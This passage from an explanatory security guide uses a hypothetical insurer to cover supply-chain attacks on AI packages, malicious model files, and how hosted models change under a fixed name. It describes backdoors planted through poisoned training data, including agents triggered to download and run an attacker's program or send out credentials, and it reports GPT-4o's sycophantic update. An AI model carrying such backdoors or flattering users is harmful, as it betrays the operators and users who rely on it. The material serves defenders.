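Attestation can show that a server is running the program the operator expects, but not whether someone tampered with that program before the operator chose it. Most AI software arrives as packages, which pass through several automated steps before reaching a server.

### From source code to an installed package

Suppose the insurer wants to switch between Kimi K3 and another company's model without rewriting its own software. It installs LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a single way to call models from many providers. The gateway stores the insurer's key for each provider. A new version reaches the insurer in four steps:

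1. A developer proposes a change to the source repository, and a colleague approves it.
2. A build service copies the source code, tests it and turns it into a package. Engineers call this automated sequence, together with the upload that follows, a release pipeline.
3. The pipeline uploads the package to a registry. Python packages go to PyPI, and container images go to registries such as Docker Hub.
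4. The insurer's installation program, usually pip, downloads the package and its dependencies.

| Step | Credential needed | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the source | A developer's login or access token | Add code, or alter the release instructions |
| Building | Permission to start and approve a release | Release altered code through the real pipeline |
| Publishing | A registry token, and a signing key if the project signs its releases | Upload a package that the project never built |
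| Installing | None, for a public package | Not applicable, but the package can read credentials on the insurer's machine |

Projects used to store a long-lived registry token in their build service. Many now use trusted publishing, in which the build service identifies the repository and release process to the registry, and the registry issues a token that expires within minutes. This leaves no long-lived token for an attacker to steal.

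### How attackers compromised LiteLLM in March

In March 2026 LiteLLM still relied on stored tokens. Attackers reached them by publishing a malicious version of Trivy, Aqua's security scanner. LiteLLM's pipeline installed it because a build step automatically downloaded the latest release (JFrog, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their pipeline. Nobody had pinned the scanner to a fixed version, every step shared one environment, and that environment held the tokens for publishing to PyPI and the container registries, which the scanner did not need.

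The attackers could now bypass the pipeline. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, and soon afterwards they uploaded 1.82.8. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, 1.82.8 also added a file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

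Both compromised versions of LiteLLM looked for passwords and keys in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start). They also took cloud credentials, database passwords, and keys for logging in to other servers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Customers who ran the official container image were not affected, because LiteLLM had fixed the versions of the packages inside it. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk because another package they used would install the newest version of LiteLLM.

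Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware caused havoc on McMahon's machine, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The attack did extensive damage in forty minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

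### One unrevoked key and the October release

LiteLLM then tightened its controls with trusted publishing, signed container images, a private repository for releases, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*). Attackers still released another malicious version in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's final account, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds some of the exact times.

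| 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes a master key in a public repository. It overwrites the file but never revokes the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key and steals GitHub tokens belonging to the organisation's owner and two engineers |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
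| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the bad Docker Hub tags or pointing them to clean images |

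The master key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. The agents needed a GitHub token to make proposals, but LiteLLM had given them one with all the rights of the organisation's owner. GitHub also treated the token as having passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker skipped the extra login check that normally protects sensitive actions. The attacker used this token to run code in LiteLLM's internal repositories, and that code collected the two engineers' tokens.

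Normally, an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release and the account on the office device approves it. Under that rule, an attacker with only the engineers' tokens could have started a release but not approved it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship fixes more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's, so the release passed the two-person check even though one person had done both steps.

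Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to lift the stricter rule anyway, and probably used separate accounts to avoid attracting attention. The relaxed rule therefore made the attack quieter and easier, but restoring the stricter one would not have been enough, because a two-person rule offers little protection if one account can switch it off.

LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release, according to a later post by LiteLLM (2026). Checking the container image's signature, as the company had advised since March, would therefore probably not have helped. However, the build records listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm", so an operator who required the exact repository name could have rejected the image.

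The malware ran whenever Python started. It stole cloud logins, saved browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools, and it tried to read the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. It could have stolen the insurer's keys for both models. Help Net Security reported that about four and a half hours after the thefts, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which gave access to AI models.

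### How TanStack's malicious packages got valid provenance

The malicious TanStack packages of 11 May had provenance records that named the right repository, so a strict check of the repository name would not have caught them. TanStack used trusted publishing, so the attackers did not need to steal a stored publishing token.

The attackers' code got into the release job through a cache of reused files, which the job shared with an automatic test of changes proposed by outsiders, according to Dr. Web's *42 TanStack-Pakete vergiftet* (2026). The code could then read the job's identity token from memory. It exchanged the token for permission to publish, as The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) explains, and published every malicious version within six minutes.

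The provenance standard SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their records:

| Build level | What it requires | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong source |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Forging or altering a record after the build |
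| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Forging a record from inside a build, or tampering with another build |

The malicious packages carried valid level 3 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). The records correctly named the release process, but malicious code was running inside it.

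The level 3 label was arguably undeserved, because the attackers got in by using one build to plant false entries in a cache that another build used, which SLSA's isolation requirement forbids. A buyer who receives a level 3 claim should ask who checked the isolation and whether builds of outsiders' proposed changes share a cache with release builds.

Similar attacks followed. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes GitHub had made by July to hinder such attacks. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September.

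### The worm's effect on Mistral AI and OpenAI

The TanStack malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, was a worm that used publishing credentials it found on a victim's machine to release infected versions of the victim's packages. It spread to more than 170 packages in May. The security company Wiz attributes it with high confidence to TeamPCP, a group that security researchers also link to the Trivy attack and the March attack on LiteLLM.

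One of the infected packages was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library that customers use to call Mistral AI's models. The malware ran when a program loaded the library, so a customer could lose credentials without any change to the models. The worm also infected Mistral's npm packages. LiteLLM, whose gateway can reach Mistral's models, avoided this infection because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of using the library. An operator that makes only a few simple calls to a provider can do the same and remove one supplier from its list.

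OpenAI responded to the attack by replacing its signing certificates. A signing certificate lets a computer confirm that a program comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the matching private key could pass off malware as an OpenAI program. Replacing a certificate inconveniences customers, because once a company revokes the old one, computers may reject programs signed with it, and users have to install newly signed versions.

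### Pinning packages by hash

In all three attacks, pinning by hash would have protected an operator who was already using a clean version. The insurer would list the exact version and hash of LiteLLM and of every package that LiteLLM needs. It could then set pip to refuse any file whose hash is not on the list. A new release would have no effect until someone at the insurer changed the list.

Container images also need to be identified by hash, because a hash always refers to the same image. A tag such as `latest` is a label that can be moved to a different image. In October, four Docker Hub tags pointed to the malicious image for more than two and a half hours.

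The list should also cover tools that never run on the server. LiteLLM had pinned the packages in its container image but not the scanner that checked them. Pinning also doesn't show that the chosen version is safe. If the insurer had updated its list at noon on 21 October, it would have pinned the malicious version.

### How long to wait before installing

People usually notice malicious releases soon after they appear, so an operator can avoid many of them by waiting before installing any new release. The table shows how well two waiting periods would have worked against this year's attacks.

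| Malicious release | Available for | Two-hour wait | One-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | About 40 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| TanStack on npm, May | About 90 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 hour 43 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM on Docker Hub, October | 2 hours 33 minutes | Does not avoid it | Avoids it |

OpenNET's *В 42 NPM-пакета TanStack интегрирован самораспространяющийся червь* reports that someone noticed the compromised TanStack packages after 20 minutes. A one-day rule would have prevented the insurer from installing the October package until 11:39 on 22 October, more than 22 hours after PyPI quarantined it.

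Without a waiting rule, the risk depends on how often an operator installs the newest version. If the insurer had installed it once a day, at a random time, it would have had about a 7% chance of getting the October package (103 of the day's 1,440 minutes). If it had rebuilt its software every hour, it would certainly have installed the package.

Waiting works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime; otherwise it just delays the infection. Security companies scan packages as they appear, and several spotted the October attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). However, all four releases in the table contained malware that began stealing data immediately and was caught quickly. A short wait would not have helped SolarWinds customers, who ran the altered update for months before anyone found the malicious code.

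Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a later safe release. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but its code for checking customers' keys had a flaw that could let an attacker send commands to the database. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7, so operators who stayed on 1.82.6 to avoid malicious releases remained vulnerable to another kind of attack.

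A public fix can make the delay more dangerous, since attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can now do this before users have time to upgrade. In October it announced that it will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This will help organisations with access to the registry, but other users will still have to upgrade after the fix is public.

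A fixed waiting period for every update is therefore a poor rule. Waiting a few days is sensible for new features and routine improvements. But if an update fixes a serious flaw that attackers could reach in the operator's own system, the operator should install it after some quick checks. Attackers can label malware as an urgent fix, so someone should confirm the announcement through another channel and compare the package with the public source code. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware was in the package but not in the public source. The TanStack packages included a new 2.3-megabyte file of deliberately unreadable code. Comparing a package with its source takes skill, because the two often differ for legitimate reasons.

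### Protecting the operator's own pipeline

An operator that combines packages with its own code also has a release pipeline, and the malware in all three attacks searched such pipelines for credentials.

The operator should run tests, security scans and publishing in separate, isolated environments. LiteLLM adopted this arrangement after March. If it had done so earlier, the malicious scanner would have found no publishing tokens. Builds that run outsiders' code should not share a cache with releases. The operator should also restrict outgoing connections. The insurer's gateway needs to reach two model providers and little else, so a firewall that allowed only those connections would have blocked the route the October malware used to send out stolen data. Such a firewall might not stop every worm in a build environment. Mini Shai-Hulud, for example, could also send data through GitHub, which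 many build machines need to reach.

Each credential should allow only the actions its user needs. LiteLLM's agents needed permission to propose changes, and a token limited to that would not have let the attacker take over every repository. Short-lived tokens also help, but the TanStack attackers needed theirs for only a few minutes.

When a key leaks, somebody has to revoke it and then test that it no longer works. LiteLLM noticed its leak quickly in May and put the key on a list for revocation, but the key still worked 136 days later. Deleting the file from the repository could not replace revocation, because anyone could have copied the key while it was public.

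Releases should require approval from two people using separate devices, and at least one approval should need something that a stolen token cannot supply, such as pressing a button on a hardware security key. Changes to the release rules should require the same two approvals. Otherwise, an attacker who steals an administrator's token can switch off the two-person rule, as the attacker did with LiteLLM's other protections. People are most tempted to relax the rule when work is urgent.

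### Recovering from a malicious package

If a machine has installed a malicious package, removing the package does not make it safe again. The malware may already have copied the machine's credentials or installed another program. The operator should:

1. Search installation and build logs for the bad version on every machine. Temporary build machines may no longer exist, but the malware could have stolen their credentials.
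2. Disconnect the affected machines and save evidence. In October, even running pip to check the installed version started the malware again, so LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files directly.
3. Rebuild the machines from clean copies.
4. Replace every credential that the malware could have read, working from a machine that never had the package.
5. Search the logs of cloud and model providers for use of the old credentials.

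The insurer's list for the fourth step would include its keys for both model providers, the database password, its cloud credentials and any developer tokens on the affected machines. The insurer should not wait for proof that someone has used them.

An operator replacing credentials should first revoke any that can read or create others, even if this stops some services for a while. Aqua, the maker of Trivy, began replacing its credentials after an earlier attack that it disclosed on 1 March, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. The process took a few days, and Aqua believes that the attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. This could explain how the attacker kept access and released the malicious scanner on 19 March.

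On developers' machines, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm installed a program that checked the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and could try to delete the user's files if the token stopped working. It was therefore safest to switch off the affected machine or remove the program first, then immediately revoke the token from another machine.

The operator should also expect the first explanation of an attack to change. On 21 October LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and found tokens in its logs. Two days later it traced the attack to the master key from May. By then it had removed every member but one from its GitHub organisation and begun revoking every token on every internal system. These disruptive steps did not depend on the first explanation being right.

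## Accepting a downloaded model

An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) usually comes from a public registry, like a software package. Its weights are much harder to inspect than a package's source code, because nobody can find malicious behaviour by reading billions of numbers.

### What arrives with the weights

If the insurer downloads Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, it receives a whole folder of files.

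| Part of the download | What it does | What an altered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | Give wrong answers, always or only on certain inputs |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into tokens and back | Change the words the model receives or the user sees |
| Prompt template | Arranges instructions and requests in the layout the model expects | Add a hidden instruction to every request |
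| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and default settings, and can name code to load | Degrade the replies, or point the server to other code |
| Loading code | Builds the model, and sometimes prepares requests or edits replies | Anything the serving program has permission to do |

Large models need expensive hardware, so third parties often publish compressed versions that store each weight less precisely. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of cutting each weight from 32 bits to 8. Whoever compresses the model can alter its weights, so they belong on the operator's list of parties who can change the model.

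Compressing a model can make it dangerous even when the person doing it is honest, because an attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once compression rounds its weights. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites work that achieved this with GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. The insurer therefore has to test the version it will run.

### Files that run code when loaded

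Python programs can save data in a format called pickle, which many AI developers have used for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and some of them call functions by name. A genuine file calls functions that create tables of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that runs operating-system commands, so the attacker's program starts as soon as someone loads the file.

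The best-documented count of such uploads is from February 2024, when researchers disclosed about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face (Cesarano and Monperrus). Smith and Ingram report that more turned up in early 2025. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives the site's total as about 1.7 million models, so the known cases are a tiny share, though they include only files that somebody recognised as malicious.

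The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain only a description of each table, followed by the numbers, with no instructions to execute. The security blog Hive Security prefers it to PyTorch's "weights only" option, which restricts what a pickle file can do while loading.

A downloaded model can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format. vLLM's command for Kimi K3, for example, lets the server run code that comes with the model. Keras, another AI library, used to run code hidden in Lambda layers, which are custom steps inside a model. Later versions have a safe mode that blocks this, but Smith and Ingram warn that Keras still loads files from version 2.12 or earlier without this protection. An attacker can therefore use an old-style file against someone with an up-to-date library.

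Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, suspicious pickle files and leaked passwords or keys, and also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). A pickle scanner typically reads a file's instructions without executing them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. This catches crude attacks, but an attacker may find a harmful function that the scanner doesn't look for, or build a file that the scanner and the AI library read differently. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites bugs in one scanner, Picklescan, that let malicious PyTorch files through. Scanners also can't detect behaviour trained into the weights, because it involves no code.

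### Reused account names

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by account name and model name. After an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this.

In the simpler case, a developer deletes its account and the model disappears with it. Programs that request the model fail until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a malicious model under the model's original name. The failures at least warn operators.

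In the other case, users get no warning. A developer transfers its models to a new account, perhaps after an acquisition, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the developer then deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model under the old model name, which takes precedence over the redirect. Programs that still use the old name keep working but load the attacker's model.

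Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI still offered some models as verified after their authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computer. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

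Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment, but the underlying problem remained when the researchers published in September 2025. They recommend pinning a model to one commit, a fixed state of its repository identified by a hash, so that an attacker who takes over the name cannot substitute other files. To do this, the insurer would have to add the commit's hash to its vLLM command for Kimi K3.

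### Altered templates and wrappers

An attacker can also copy a genuine model, leave the weights untouched and change the files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that splits such a change between a configuration file and a wrapper, the script that prepares requests and formats replies, so that neither file looks suspicious alone.

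The wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker. Each time the model replies, the wrapper makes two checks:

1. It combines the marker with a secret key, hashes the result and compares it with a value in the configuration file.
2. It hashes its own text, ignoring comments and spacing, and compares that with another value in the configuration file.

The wrapper alters the reply only when both hashes match. Someone who reads the configuration file sees only two hashes, and hashes are common in such files.

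The researchers tested this on fifteen models, using harmless changes such as an added banner or disclaimer. The wrapper made the right decision every time. In the five models they studied most closely, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases without defences, and in 68% to 82% with any one of four defences. One of the four was signing the model but not the wrapper or configuration. That signature does not affect the wrapper, yet the altered output got through less often with it, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

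Ordinary tests of ability would probably miss the change. Accuracy on classification, reasoning and questions about images moved by less than two percentage points. Only a test that compared image captions word for word showed a large drop.

The attack's practical weakness is that the secret key is not in the published files, so somebody has to place it on the operator's machine, and an attacker who can do that may have easier options. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key, but a reviewer would be more likely to spot it. Arif and colleagues point out that signing every file blocks the change. This works only if the operator insists on the original developer's signature, because an attacker who uploads an altered copy can sign that copy too.

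### Poisoned training data

A developer can publish exactly the weights it intended without knowing everything the model will do. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can put text on the web, so an attacker may poison the training data with examples that teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned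 documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of its training data. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples), the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data.

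The result is narrow, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would do an attacker little good. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study also did not test whether a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

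In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name in the user's request, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols planted in the surrounding text, it did so for 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

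This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests. Together the two studies suggest that a few hundred documents can teach a trivial behaviour, but a reliable and harmful one may take many more. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

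An attacker can tamper with a model by fine-tuning it and uploading the result, without having to plant poisoned training data on the web. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned to send out login credentials whenever its instructions give the year as 2026. The visible reply is the same whether or not the agent sends them, so a tester who reads only the replies would not notice the theft.

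### Why repeating the training proves little

Ordinary software allows a strong check on the developer. If the build always gives the same result, an outsider can compile the published source code and compare the hash of the compiled program with that of the released one. A match shows that the released program came from that source.

Training normally gives different weights on each run, partly because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators split a sum among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first,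 but they can grow because every training step builds on the one before.

A developer can make training run in a fixed order, which usually slows it somewhat, but an outsider would still need the same hardware, software and data, and the money for a second training run, to repeat it exactly. An exact repeat would also reproduce any poison in the data, so it would show that the developer followed the stated recipe but not that the recipe was safe.

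As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a hash of the weights therefore doesn't show whether the claimed training procedure produced them. Other steps are easier to check. Converting a model from one file format to another usually gives the same result every time, so the insurer can convert the model itself and compare the files. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that tried to recreate published compressed files bit for bit from the developers' full-precision versions. If a third party's file doesn't match, the insurer can compress the original itself.

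A developer can also sign a statement of how it trained the model, like a provenance record for a package, or list the training data in a bill of materials. The operator still has to decide whether to believe the developer.

### How well researchers can find hidden behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a conversation, which can make it repeat some of those examples. The scanner then tries fragments of the output as possible triggers and looks for two signs: the model attends to the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its replies become much less varied. An approximate trigger is often enough, because part of the real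 one can also set off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that gives a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 about one time in 18. The scanner also worked on most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and would fit on one accelerator, whereas vLLM's instructions for Kimi K3 call for eight.

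The scanner may fail if the model has not memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor that responds to meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Their method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and prompts about Harry Potter produced some of the largest differences. The method is less informative if the test prompts contain nothing like the trigger, and someone has to work out what the prompts with the largest differences have in common.

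*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When Khilar trained eight further models to evade the method, the trigger was no longer at the top of the overall ranking.

These methods can find some backdoors that researchers planted in fairly small models. None can show that a model has no backdoor, and an attacker can test a model against the published methods before releasing it.

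### Signing the whole model

The OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a list of files and their hashes. The list can include the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and if any listed file changes, it no longer matches its hash. The standard's software checks the signature and then every hash on the list (*model-signing 1.1.1*).

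A developer can sign a model with its own long-term key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the signer and is valid just long enough to sign one model, and it records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that a company can watch this log for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. The operator has to specify which signer the verification software should accept. Otherwise, the software could accept a valid signature from a stranger or from an account with a lookalike name.

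### An acceptance procedure

The insurer could accept Kimi K3, or any other model, as follows:

1. Find the developer's official account through the developer's own website, choose one commit and download all the files to an isolated machine.
2. Verify the developer's signature and make sure that no file is missing from the signed list. If the developer does not sign its models, compare the hashes with any it publishes elsewhere.
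3. Reject pickle files if a safetensors version exists. Read the template, configuration and loading code, and compare them with the developer's originals if the model came through a third party.
4. Load the model on a machine with no credentials and no internet access, and log any attempt to open a connection or change unrelated files.
5. Test the exact version that will go into service, with the same template and settings, and record any commands it issues as well as its replies. Run a backdoor scanner if one supports the model.
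6. Hash and sign the accepted folder, keep a copy in the insurer's own storage, and let servers load only that copy.

Because ordinary words can be triggers, the tests in step 5 should include the insurer's name, its folder names, typical customer letters and several dates.

| Step | Code that runs on loading | Substitution | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commit and own signed copy | Blocks code added later | Blocks later replacement | No protection |
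| Developer's signature on every file | Blocks code added after signing | Blocks it, if the insurer checks the signer's identity | Blocks only changes made after signing |
| Safetensors | Protects the weight files, not the loading code | No protection | No protection |
| Reading the template and code | May find it | May find altered text or code | No protection |
| Isolated loading | Limits the damage and may reveal the code | May reveal malicious code | No protection |
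| Behavioural tests | Little protection | May reveal changed replies | Find it only if a test includes the trigger |
| Backdoor scanner | No protection | Little protection | Finds some simple backdoors |

The checks cover hidden behaviour least well, so the insurer should also limit what the model can do in service. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A model that drafts letters does not need to run commands. If it has no tools and an employee reads each letter before it goes out, a backdoor can do little more than produce a bad draft, though the employee may miss a subtle error.

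## Managing updates to a hosted model

The acceptance procedure for a downloaded model ends with the insurer storing a signed copy. A customer of a hosted model never receives a copy, so it has nothing to hash or sign, and the provider can change the system at any time. The customer can still request a specific version and test it on its own work, but both measures cover less than they seem to.

### What can change while the name stays the same

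Suppose the insurer now drafts its letters with a hosted model and puts the model's name in every request. The name usually identifies the weights, but the reply also depends on many other things, and the provider can change any of them without changing the name. In the table, the examples for filters, numerical precision and hardware are hypothetical, and the others happened.

| What changes | Example | Possible effect on the insurer's letters |
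|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained version | The tone or judgement shifts in every letter |
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short | Letters leave out explanations |
| Filters | A provider tightens the program that blocks harmful text | The service refuses to draft a letter about an assault |
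| Request routing | Anthropic sent short requests to servers set up for long ones | Some letters get worse while others stay the same |
| Numerical precision | A provider stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory | Small errors appear, perhaps in sums of money |
| Compiler | A compiler fault removed the most probable token | An odd word appears now and then |
| Hardware | A provider moves requests to another make of chip | Letters pick up a fault that only that chip has |
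| Default settings | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort | The model makes more mistakes in complicated claims |

Many of these changes are improvements. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights, according to its *Changelog*, and in March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images. Even a fix can cause trouble for customers whose instructions worked around the bug. Changed defaults can also affect confidentiality. In May, OpenAI began keeping cached prompts for 24 hours by default, instead of only in memory, for customers without a zero-retention arrangement.

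### What a version name fixes

Some model names are snapshots, which always refer to the same version. Others are aliases, which refer to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

| Name in the request | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed version, until Anthropic retires it |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | One fixed version, until OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026 |
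| `chat-latest` | The latest model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI regularly replaces |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | A Flash model of Google's choice, which changed in January and May 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | Gemini 3.8 Flash, since 8 October 2026 |

The two Claude names look alike, but only `claude-sonnet-4-6` is fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that undated names are snapshots from the 4.6 generation onward but aliases for earlier models. OpenAI also seems to be dropping dates. *Deprecation notice*, a list on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a dated name for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.6, and the only name in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is undated. Customers therefore have to read the provider's terms to find out whether a name is fixed.

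Even a full version number does not guarantee that a customer will keep getting the same model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers' programs kept working, but they used a model the customers had not chosen. When OpenAI shuts down a model, its standard service rejects requests for it, which is more disruptive but makes the change hard to miss.

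Even a true snapshot covers only part of the system. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it may change the request router, the safety filters and the code that samples tokens. If a model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

Naming a model version in a program also doesn't control which model the provider's own apps use. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still let programs call it. The insurer's staff could therefore have lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT while the insurer's software was still using it.

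### A training update: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

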